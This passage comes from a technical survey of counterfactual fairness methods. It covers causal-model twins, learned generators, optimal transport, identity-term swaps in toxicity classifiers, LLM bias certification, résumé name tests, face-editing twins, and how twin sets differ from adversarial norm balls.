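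In the smaller COMPAS model, sex, age and race have no causes, and the number of prior offences is a linear function of all three plus noise. Changing a defendant's sex therefore changes only one other feature, and by the same amount for everyone. This can give a twin an impossible value. If men had 1.5 more prior offences than women of the same age and race, a man with no prior offences would have a female twin with −1.5. An equation designed for counts would avoid this, but its noise would no longer be additive, and a defendant could have several possible twins.

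The choice of graph matters at least as much as the choice of equations. In the Adult model, sex has no effect on marital status, so a married woman always has a married male twin. The model also implies that sex and marital status are statistically independent, which anyone can check against the data. Adult also records occupation, but the model leaves it out. A bank or employer that wanted its classifier to use occupation would have to decide whether sex affects it and, if so, fit another equation. Ehyaei and colleagues suspect that the model's linear form fits Adult poorly.

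### Learned generators

Choosing a graph and fitting an equation for each feature is laborious when there are dozens of features, but neural networks can generate the twins instead. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder turns a person's record into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the record from the code. The decoder also receives the sensitive attribute $A$, so the code can serve as the noise terms. To make a twin, one encodes the person's record, then runs the decoder on the same code with a different value of $A$.

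This fails if the code contains information about $A$. The decoder can then rebuild the record from the code alone, without using the new value, so the twin comes out almost unchanged. Ordinary training of the autoencoder does not prevent this. Grari and colleagues measured the dependence between code and attribute on a scale from 0 (independence) to 1, and found a value of 0.90 on a motor insurance dataset where the sensitive attribute was the driver's age.

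To remove the information, they add an adversary, a third network that learns to predict $A$ from the code. Leaving out a term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, and the weights on the parts of the record, the objective is

$$\min_{\text{encoder, decoder}} \; \max_{\text{adversary}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x, y \mid u, a) + \lambda \log p(a \mid u)\big].$$

The first term is small when the decoder accurately rebuilds the features $x$ and label $y$ from the code $u$ and the attribute $a$. The second is small when even the best adversary predicts $a$ badly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. On the motor data, the dependence fell from 0.90 to 0.29, but the error in rebuilding the features rose from 0.25 to 0.47. On Adult, with an encoder that received the features and label but not sex, the dependence fell from 0.61 to 0.18.

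Earlier autoencoder methods penalised differences between the distributions of codes for each value of the attribute. This works for two sexes but not for continuous age, because hardly anyone shares an exact value. An adversary avoids the problem by predicting age as a number. The decoder can then produce a twin of any age, so the set of twins is infinite and the training procedure has to choose which ages to try.

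Grari and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated car insurer, where they could compute the true twins. Customers had five hidden traits, such as aggressiveness and inattention, and the policyholder's age was the sensitive attribute. In the version with two age groups, they trained predictors to give generated twins similar predictions, then measured how much the predictions differed between true twins. The average squared gap in log-odds was about 0.18 without fairness training, 0.13 with twins from an ordinary autoencoder, and 0.0014 with twins from the adversarial method. At least in this simulation, the adversarial method's twins were close enough to the true ones to remove nearly all of the unequal treatment, though accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.2%.

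A code that is independent of $A$ still does not guarantee the right twin. In the toy model, a code could contain $U_1$ for people with $A = 0$ and $-U_1$ for people with $A = 1$. It would be independent of $A$ and let the decoder rebuild every record perfectly, but the decoder would produce the reversed twin.

*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) addresses this ambiguity. Its method needs less causal knowledge than fitted equations, because the analyst only has to sort the features into those that the sensitive attribute may affect and those that it does not. A generator network takes a person's record and outputs two versions of the affected features, one for each value of a two-valued attribute. The researchers train it to reproduce the recorded version, then replace that reproduction with the actual recorded values. A discriminator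 network receives both versions, along with the unaffected features, and learns to identify the recorded one. The generator trains against the discriminator until the discriminator can't tell which version was recorded. At that point, the generated twins have the same distribution as real members of the other group with the same unaffected features.

Ma and colleagues suggest treating a feature as affected if the analyst is unsure. But if the women in a dataset are younger than the men only because of how the data were collected, a generator that treats age as affected by sex will wrongly make a woman's male twin older.

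Matching distributions is not enough to select one twin. Ma and colleagues consider a single continuous affected feature which, within each group, either always rises or always falls as its noise term increases. Let $F_a(m)$ be the share of group $a$, among people with the same unaffected features, whose value is at most $m$. They prove that the generator converges to one of two answers:

$$F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(m)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad F_{a'}^{-1}\big(1 - F_a(m)\big).$$

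The twin has either the same rank in the other group or the opposite rank. In the toy model, an income of 1.2 is at the 88th percentile among people with $A = 0$. The additive equation gives the twin an income of 3.2, which is at the 88th percentile among people with $A = 1$, and the reversed equation gives 0.8, which is at the 12th.

In ordinary statistics, an estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the data grow. In the conference version of the paper, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) redefine the term to allow for the ambiguity, so a generator can be consistent while converging to either answer. They also warn that without assumptions that narrow down the possible twins, nobody can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness "even with infinite data".

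Their remedy is to train ten generators and guard against the one whose twins receive the most unequal predictions. But all ten may converge to the same answer. Protecting fully against both answers could also make the predictor much less accurate. In the toy model, it would have to give the applicant with income 1.2 the same score as men with incomes of 3.2 and 0.8. The man with 3.2 has possible twins at 1.2 and −1.2, so women with those two incomes would also need equal scores, and income could no longer separate high earners from low earners within either group. Ma and colleagues note that the two answers are nearly the same when the feature varies little within each group, but incomes usually vary a lot.

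The proof also covers only one affected feature. With two, there can be infinitely many answers, because rotating a pair of independent standard normal noise terms by any angle leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In simulations based on law school data, where the researchers knew the true twins, the method still beat other methods by up to about 30% on a score that combines accuracy and fairness.

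### Matching groups without a graph

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara et al., 2021) pairs the two groups directly, without structural equations. A person's counterfactual is their partner in the other group. Optimal transport selects the pairing with the smallest average squared distance between partners. If the groups differ in size, a person may have several partners with different weights.

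De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport recovers the causal twins in specific cases. The two methods can agree only if the twins of one group have the same distribution as the real members of the other. This holds in the toy model because nothing causes $A$, and $A$ is correlated only with its effects. It would fail if, for instance, the men in a dataset happened to be older than the women, since optimal transport would then change people's ages along with their sex.

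The causal change must also turn one group into the other with the smallest possible average squared distance between paired people. This holds in the toy model because $A$ moves everyone by the same amount. It also holds in any linear additive noise model whose sensitive attribute is independent of the noise terms.

Optimal transport and the causal model can give different twins when the attribute changes how features affect one another. Suppose $A$ has no effect on income, so $X_1 = U_1$ in both groups, but $X_2 = X_1 + U_2$ when $A = 0$ and $X_2 = -X_1 + U_2$ when $A = 1$. Someone with $A = 0$, $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 1$ has $U_1 = 1$ and $U_2 = 0$, so their causal twin has $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$. Optimal transport pairs them with someone at about $(0.45, 0.45)$. It changes their income, even though $A$ does not affect income, because this shortens the average distance.

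*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) lists this lack of causal ordering as a limitation of transport-based models and credits Machado and colleagues with pointing it out. Sequential versions of the method address this by matching one feature at a time, causes before effects, and comparing only people who agree on the features already matched. In the example, income has the same distribution in both groups, so it stays at 1. Among people with that income, the median of $X_2$ is 1 for $A = 0$ and −1 for $A = 1$, so the sequential method maps 1 to −1 and finds the causal twin.

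To do this, it again needs a causal graph. It also assumes that a person keeps the same rank at every step, which additive noise models guarantee but the reversed income equation violates. *Canonical Representations* fixes the distributions first and then lets the analyst explicitly choose how to pair them.

### Changing only the effects judged unfair

A full twin changes everything that the sensitive attribute affects. Some of those effects may seem acceptable. An employer might think it unfair to penalise a woman for having received less training than a man would have, but fair to consider which jobs she applied for. Ma and colleagues cite Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) as examples of work on fairness along particular causal paths.

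A path-specific twin uses the new value of $A$ for the effects judged unfair and the recorded value for the rest. In the toy model, $A$ affects income directly and affects $X_2$ both directly and through income. The table shows the applicant with $U_1 = 1.2$ and $U_2 = 0.8$ under different judgements about which effects are unfair.

| Effects of $A$ that change | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_1 + X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
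| None (the recorded applicant) | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| All (the full twin) | 3.2 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Income and its consequences for $X_2$ | 3.2 | −2.4 | 0.8 |
| The direct effect on $X_2$ | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Income without its consequences for $X_2$ | 3.2 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Suppose a regulator objects to unequal pay but accepts the direct effect of sex on savings and debts. The relevant twin has $X_1 = 3.2$ and $X_2 = 0 - 3.2 + 0.8 = -2.4$. This is the applicant as she would be if her employers, but nobody else, had treated her as a man. The twin's higher income lowers $X_2$ by the same amount, so a bank that scores people by $X_1 + X_2$ gives the applicant and this twin the same score, although it scores her full twin one point higher. If the regulator objects only to the direct effect on $X_2$, the twin again scores one point higher than the applicant. Whether the bank passes therefore depends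 on a moral judgement about pay and saving.

Whether to change $A$ in the classifier's own input is a separate choice. If the classifier uses that column, sex affects the decision directly. Few people would defend this, so the twin would normally have the new value in that column.

Path-specific twins need more causal detail than full twins. Fitted equations can separate one path from another, but the generator of Ma and colleagues and ordinary optimal transport cannot, because they change all affected features together. In the Adult model, an analyst might regard the direct effect of sex on working hours as a matter of choice and its effect on education as unfair. With the invented coefficients above, the woman who works 38 hours would then have a male twin who works 38.1 hours instead of 43.1, because only the change in education would affect his hours.

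## Building twins for text and images

The twins so far came from tables, where each feature has its own column and, at least in principle, its own equation. Comments and photographs have no such columns, and nobody can write down how sex affects each word or pixel. Researchers therefore edit the input itself. They replace the word that names a group in a sentence, or have an image model redraw a photographed face with features of the other sex.

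None of the studies below trained a model on the largest loss over a twin set. They averaged over twins, penalised differences between pairs of twins, or only tested finished models. The results still bear on worst-twin training, because the larger of two losses is their average plus half the gap between them:

$$\max(\ell_0, \ell_1) = \frac{\ell_0 + \ell_1}{2} + \frac{|\ell_0 - \ell_1|}{2}.$$

Adding twins to the training data lowers the average loss, and a penalty on pairs lowers the gap between twins. Worst-twin training does both, and it depends as much as the other two methods on having the right twins.

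### Swapping the words that name a group

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that flag toxic comments on internet forums. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They built twins by replacing one identity term with another wherever it occurred, using a list of 50 terms such as "gay", "straight" and "Muslim", so a comment without any of these terms has no twins.

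The sensitive attribute here is the group a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. Swapping one word assumes the rest of the sentence would have stayed the same. This is reasonable for "Some people are gay", but a swap turns "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to church", when the natural twin is "Jews go to temple". The bank's auditor made the same mistake by editing only the sex column.

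Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or not. They used 35 of the identity terms in training and kept the rest for testing. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Augmentation adds twins to the training data with the original comment's label. The pairing penalty adds to the loss any difference in score between a comment and a randomly chosen twin, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how much this difference matters relative to accuracy.

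The table shows the average difference in predicted toxicity between a comment and its twins. Garg and colleagues measured it on short comments from another forum, where people mention identity groups more often.

| Method | Non-toxic comments, training terms | Toxic comments, training terms | Non-toxic comments, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
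| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Pairing on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

Augmentation barely reduced the gap on non-toxic comments, and it raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226 on non-toxic sentences built from templates. The pairing penalty nearly closed the gap. These results fit the earlier point that averaging over twins does little to reduce the difference between them when the model is restricted. All the methods ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about equally well.

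But no method reduced the gap much for terms outside the training list. Even the strongest penalty only reduced it from 0.091 to 0.076, so a classifier can treat the listed twins almost identically and still treat other groups unequally.

Garg and colleagues also report each classifier's toxicity scores for five harmless sentences of the form "Some people are …". If we treat the five as one twin set, we can compute the average and largest log loss from those scores.

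| Group named | Ordinary | Blindness | Augmentation | Pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Christian (held out) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Average loss | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Worst-twin loss | 3.91 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.15 |

Blindness treats the four training terms identically but classifies all four sentences as toxic, because the placeholder has become a sign of toxicity. Measuring the gap between those four sentences would not detect this. Augmentation has a lower average loss than blindness but a higher worst-twin loss, because it still gives one of the five sentences a score of 0.82.

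Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, tried to lengthen the list automatically. They started with ten pairs of terms and used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to find other pairs that occur in similar contexts. On the Wikipedia comments, pairing with the original ten reduced the average gap from 0.0084 to 0.0057, and pairing with the longer list reduced it to 0.0008. However, they measured the gap on the longer list, which favours the classifier trained on it. That classifier also caught only 73% of toxic comments, down from 83% with ordinary training.

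Some of their example pairs are doubtful twins. Replacing "guy" with "wife" changes marital status as well as sex, and replacing "Trump" with "Obama" changes which politician the comment is about. A longer list covers more groups, but someone still has to check it.

### Pairs that need different labels

"That's so gay" is an insult on many forums but "That's so straight" is not, so copying the toxic label to the second sentence is wrong. Such pairs, which Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals, account for part of the drop in toxic comments detected under the pairing penalty. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. The penalised classifier caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed, and none of these had an asymmetric counterfactual.

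One proposal is to apply the penalty only to non-toxic comments. Most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, although there are exceptions, such as "black power" becoming "white power". But if a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, most swaps remove the attack, so the twins should have a different label.

The remedy failed in practice. The penalised classifier hardly distinguished between twins of toxic comments either (see the table of gaps), although the penalty applied only to non-toxic comments. Garg and colleagues traced this to how the network represents words. The average similarity between identity terms, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, was 0.25 after ordinary training and 0.81 after pairing on non-toxic comments with λ = 5. Once the network represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically, it cannot distinguish them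 in an insult. Worst-twin training restricted to non-toxic comments would probably have the same problem, since representing identity terms alike is an easy way to give twins equal scores.

The penalty also had mixed effects on fairness between identity groups. With λ = 5, the average difference between groups in the share of harmless comments the classifier passed fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the average difference in the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112.

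### Counterfactual prompts for language models

A language model outputs free text, so equal treatment is harder to define than equality of two scores. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, define a counterfactual prompt set as prompts that differ only in the group they mention, where the group should make no difference to the answer. This excludes asymmetric cases, such as a question about how to prepare for becoming a parent, where the answer may reasonably depend on sex.

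Their method puts the same random string of tokens in front of every prompt in a set, sends the prompts to the model and has a bias detector judge the answers together. Fifty repetitions give a 95% confidence interval for the probability of unbiased answers when the prefix is random. They tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 250 prompt sets about professions, each with a male and a female version, the average interval was close to 0.92–1.0 for every model. For 48 sets about racial stereotypes, it ranged from 0.71–0.92 for Vicuna-13B to 0.93–1.0 for GPT-4. Some models did much worse when the prefixes came from known jailbreaks, texts designed to get around safety training.

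A model that passes all fifty trials gets a lower bound of only 0.93, so it could still be biased in up to 7% of cases. The certificate also depends on the detector, which matched human judgements 76% of the time on the profession prompts. Because the certificate describes average behaviour over random prefixes, a high bound does not rule out a biased answer to a particular prompt. *Lumos* (2025) includes similar specifications in a broader framework for certifying language model systems.

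In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of counterfactual prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the answers should be the same, should differ, or could reasonably do either. They then used the prompts to train a small language model with reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

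Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between twins, partly because the reward model tended to score the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. One remedy averaged an answer's reward under both prompts. This has the same weakness as augmentation, because training can still favour an answer with a high average even if its two rewards are far apart.

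Penalising the difference between rewards is better, but rewards under two different prompts have no common scale. The most successful remedy therefore compares answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the model's answers to them, and $r$ the reward. Let $\tau$ swap the demographic words in an answer so that it fits the other prompt. The added objective is

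$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

If $x$ mentions a woman and $x'$ a man, the first bracket shows whether the answers written for the man would have scored as well if written for the woman. Any fixed bonus that the reward model gives to a prompt cancels out.

Three other language models judged the results and gave this objective the highest scores for equal treatment in open-ended answers. But none of the remedies fully prevented the differences from growing during training. Matching the model's word-by-word predictions did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse on free text, so a model can pass a multiple-choice test and still write unequal answers.

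In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues trained on all three kinds of pairs but applied their objectives only to pairs whose answers should be the same. This did not reduce the quality of answers that should differ. The result is more encouraging than that of pairing only non-toxic comments, perhaps because people had set rules for labelling the pairs instead of using toxicity as a rough guide. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are still open to dispute. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders compared answers about a reference patient and a counterfactual one. They found bias in 26% of cases overall, but the rate differed significantly between graders.

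### Résumés that differ in a name

Résumé tests check whether a language model would make the same hiring decision if the applicant had another name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings. The applications in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen.

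GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either favoured Black names or had no significant gap. The counts of pairs with different decisions also give the twin flip rate.

| Model | Gap in callbacks, White minus Black (points) | Twin flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% |
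| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b invited only 13% of applicants, and about 45% of those it invited had a twin whom it turned down. Its average gap is still close to zero, because its decisions favoured the White name in 1,382 pairs and the Black name in 1,421, and these differences nearly cancel. Gemma has a larger average gap but treats far more twins alike. The worst-twin loss was designed to detect cases like GPT-oss-120b.

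It is less clear that race caused these flips, because Gao and colleagues did not compare two names from the same group. Some decisions might have changed with any new name. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control for gender in *Compared to What?*. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

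This is a particular problem for a method that takes the maximum. If rewording alone gave each edited twin an independent 14% chance of a different answer, a set of five would contain at least one flip 53% of the time. Flips on the same question are surely correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but larger sets still accumulate more of this noise. That may be acceptable for training, since an applicant has reason to object to a decision that depends on trivial wording, but an audit would be wrong to attribute every flip to race or gender.

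Real effects can also be too small to flip a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the final answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. A smooth loss would reflect this shift even when the answer stays the same.

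In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. Changing the applicant's name left the facts in the summaries mostly stable, but the evaluative language varied, especially at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions unstable in both directions, which an audit of average differences could miss.

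Changing only the name may also be too little. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues completed 2,484 anonymous résumés in twelve versions each, pairing male and female with each of six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve versions listed the same jobs, schooling and skills, but the name, title, pronouns and some of the description changed. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and Mr. Ryan Allen a "technical" one. When the five models estimated a salary from the whole profile, each gave the male versions more on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

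To separate the cues, Keita and colleagues combined each name line with each style of description in 300 résumés. They tested four of the models, prompting each to act as a regular recruiter and, separately, as a senior expert. Descriptions written in the male style raised the estimate in all eight cases. With the description held fixed, a male name line raised it in four. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap.

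So the size of the measured bias depends on how the twin is built. If being a woman leads an applicant or her referees to describe her as understanding rather than technical, a full twin should be described as technical. Swapping only the names would miss that effect. But Keita and colleagues took their descriptions from lists based on stereotypes and didn't check them with human raters, so the measured gap may not match what real male and female applicants would experience.

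Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, with opposite results. It favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callback test, but gave male versions salaries \$899 higher on average in Keita and colleagues' study. The studies used different tasks and different twins, so it is hard to say which difference explains the reversal.

### Editing faces

Nobody can photograph the same person as the other sex, so image twins have to be artificial. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, made them with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They generated 720 pairs from test photographs in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, and 632 from test photographs in LFW, where the task is to recognise smiling.

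Five people then checked the pairs against a guide to ten features, including facial hair, jawline, brow ridge and hairline. They judged whether the relevant features had changed correctly and whether the rest of the face had stayed the same. Jung and colleagues kept a pair only if at least three of the five approved it, which left 230 pairs for CelebA and 144 for LFW. Five other people checked the remaining pairs and found the edit had changed the sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Hair colour stayed the same in about 96% of checks, and smiling in about 94%.

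The resulting datasets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, are for testing only. For training, the researchers used the same editing model without human filtering. If the training edits were no better than the test edits, most would have failed the human check.

On CelebA, Jung and colleagues compared ordinary training, augmentation, the pairing penalty and their own distillation method. They also measured the gap in equalized odds, a standard of group fairness. This gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a certain answer to people with the same true label. The gap would be 47 points if, for example, the classifier recognised 90% of blond women but only 43% of blond men.

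| Method | Accuracy | Twin flip rate | Equalized odds gap (points) | Flips when hair length changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 | 15.27% |
| Augmentation | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 | – |
| Pairing penalty | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 | 20.37% |
| Distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 | 10.85% |

The pairing penalty removed three quarters of the flips between twins, even with unfiltered edits, but the equalized odds gap rose by almost four points. On LFW, flips fell from 18.06% to 9.20%, and the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74. These increases are small, but they contrast with earlier results on tabular data, where fairness between twins led to group fairness under certain conditions.

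### Why hair length escapes the twins

Jung and colleagues attribute the result to features, such as hair length, that are correlated with sex but not caused by it. In their causal model, the sensitive attribute is a set of visible physical characteristics, such as a beard or an Adam's apple. Having a beard does not make someone's hair short, so a twin keeps the original hair length. Pairing therefore trains the classifier to ignore beards and jawlines, but does not penalise it for using hair length as a substitute clue to sex.

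Their Theorem 4.1 limits how unfair such a classifier can be between groups. Let $A$ be sex, $Y$ the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $X_Y$ the part of the image that shows the label and $X_G$ the part that shows hair length. If the classifier treats twins identically, then for any true label $y$ and prediction $y'$,

$$\big|P(\hat{Y} = y' \mid A = 0, Y = y) - P(\hat{Y} = y' \mid A = 1, Y = y)\big| \le \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y = y) \max_{X_G, X_G'} d(X_G, X_G'),$$

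where

$$d(X_G, X_G') = \big|P(\hat{Y} = y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat{Y} = y' \mid X_Y, X_G')\big|.$$

The left side is the gap between the sexes. The right side is the most that hair length can change the prediction, averaged over the ways the label can appear in the image. A classifier that treats twins identically can use only $X_Y$ and $X_G$. Among people with the same label, $X_Y$ has the same distribution for both sexes in this model, so any gap must come from differences in hair length.

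Suppose the classifier calls a blond person blond 90% of the time if their hair is long and 40% if it is short, so the bound is 50 points. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the classifier calls 80% of the blond women and 45% of the blond men blond. The gap is 35 points, although every person and their twin receive the same prediction. If hair length had no effect on the prediction, the bound and the gap would both be zero.

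The theorem shows that a large gap is possible, not that pairing will increase it. The evidence that it does comes from experiments in which Jung and colleagues edited the hair length in CelebA photographs and counted how often the prediction changed. The pairing penalty made the classifier more dependent on hair length than ordinary training did, as the last column of the table shows.

They also built an artificial dataset, CIFAR-10B, in which one kind of image distortion stands in for sex and another for hair length, so that they could control the correlation between the two. The stronger the correlation, the worse the pairing penalty did on group fairness. At one fairly strong setting, the penalty cut twin flips from 17.90% to 2.05% but raised the equalized odds gap from 27.46 to 33.23 points.

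Taking the maximum over the twin set instead of pairing would not solve this, because both twins have the same hair length. The worst-twin loss can only penalise a classifier for using features that differ between twins.

The remedy that Jung and colleagues propose uses an ordinarily trained network as a teacher, since it depends less on hair length than a network trained with the pairing penalty. For each photograph $x_i$ and its twin $x_i'$, they average the teacher's internal representations $f_T$ to get a target,

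$$t_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_T(x_i) + f_T(x_i')\big),$$

and train a new network to bring its own representations $f$ of both pictures close to that target:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert f(x_i) - t_i\rVert^2 + \lVert f(x_i') - t_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

They add this and the pairing penalty to the ordinary loss. The shared target makes the new network's outputs for twins more similar, and the teacher helps keep the network from relying on hair length instead.

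On CelebA, this reduced the equalized odds gap to 13.23 points, with a twin flip rate of 4.44%. The pairing penalty alone produced fewer flips, but the difference was only about four faces in 230 test pairs. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points compared with ordinary training. The equalized odds gap also depends on the teacher. On CIFAR-10B, it was 12.65 points with a teacher trained by pairing, 7.30 with an ordinary one, and 4.01 with one trained on data where the two distortions were uncorrelated.

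MFD, which trains directly for group fairness and uses no twins, did almost as well as the distillation method on CelebA. It had a flip rate of 4.61%, an equalized odds gap of 19.00 points and higher accuracy than distillation. On LFW, however, its prediction flipped between twins 16.07% of the time, compared with 7.94% for distillation.

The result for hair length also depends on how sex is defined. If the attribute were a person's sex at birth, social convention would make it a cause of hair length, and a full twin would often have different hair. Training on such twins would directly penalise the classifier for using hair length. Jung and colleagues make an exception for makeup, which is not a physical sex characteristic. Their editing model tended to remove it from women's faces, so they told the annotators to accept the change. Their twins can therefore differ in makeup but not in hair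 length, although both are matters of convention.

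## How twin sets differ from the small perturbations of adversarial robustness

Replacing a beard with bare skin, or an income of 1.2 with one of 3.2, is a large change. Most research on adversarial robustness deals with much smaller ones. Its uncertainty set is usually a norm ball of small radius $\varepsilon$ around the original. The objective differs from the worst-twin objective only in the set under the maximum:

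$$\text{norm ball:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(v_i + \delta, y_i, \theta), \qquad\qquad \text{twin set:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ell\big(v_i^{(a)}, y_i, \theta\big).$$

A ball around the original input contains infinitely many inputs, so training has to search it for the largest loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran such a search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The searches for each image ended at similar losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that they rarely miss a much larger loss. A twin set usually has only a few members, so training can compute the loss for all of them.

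The researcher also chooses $\varepsilon$. If the classifier's score is continuous, then for any applicant not exactly at the cutoff, a small enough $\varepsilon$ keeps the decision the same throughout the ball. The causal model fixes the gap between twins, so the researcher can't shrink it in this way.

### What each set represents

Mądry and colleagues define a set of allowed changes that "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". For photographs, they let the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. They use this limit to approximate the changes that people would not notice, and they call for better measures of visual similarity.

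The original label normally remains correct after a small perturbation. A counterfactual twin keeps the original label because someone has judged that sex should not affect the decision. Dwork and colleagues would like such judgements to reflect the truth about who is alike for the task, but they would accept society's best approximation where nobody knows the truth. By contrast, how much an attacker can alter an input is a factual question about the attacker's means.

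Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that researchers have often answered that question poorly. They describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated detector. The viewers want to follow the fight but will accept cropping or a picture filmed off a television screen. Both changes are large and obvious, so a classifier that withstands only tiny changes to pixels gives no protection against them. Gilmer and colleagues call such changes content-preserving and distinguish them from changes a person could not detect.

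Uncertainty sets based on meaning instead of size are therefore useful in security too, but a twin is not an attack. If a woman lied about her sex on a loan application, she would submit the same row that the auditor made by editing one column, with her own income and savings unchanged. She cannot submit her twin's application, and the bank has no reason to expect it. The twin only shows whether the bank's decision depends on her sex.

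### Gender, education and income

Ehyaei and colleagues show with a small example how an ordinary distance misjudges who is similar. Let gender $G$ be 0 for women and 1 for men, and let education $E$ and income $I$ follow

$$E = G + U_E, \qquad I = G + 2E + U_I.$$

The distance between two people is the gap in their education plus the gap in their income, and they count as similar if it is below 0.1.

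A man with $E = 1$ and $I = 1$ has noise terms $U_E = 0$ and $U_I = -2$, so his female twin has $E = 0$ and $I = -2$. The distance between them is $1 + 3 = 4$, forty times the limit, although a fair decision-maker should treat them alike.

The distance also mismeasures small changes. Suppose the man's talent for education, $U_E$, were 0.05 higher, a difference that Ehyaei and colleagues consider too small to matter. His education would rise to 1.05, and his income to 1.1 because education counts double in the income equation. He would then be 0.15 away from his original position and no longer count as similar to himself. The same increase in $U_I$ would move him by only 0.05.

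An ordinary ball in this model can also admit people who differ more in talent than some of those it leaves out. A man with $E = 1.05$ and $I = 1$ is 0.05 away from the first man, well within the limit. But the equations give him $U_E = 0.05$ and $U_I = -2.1$, so he differs by 0.15 in the noise terms.

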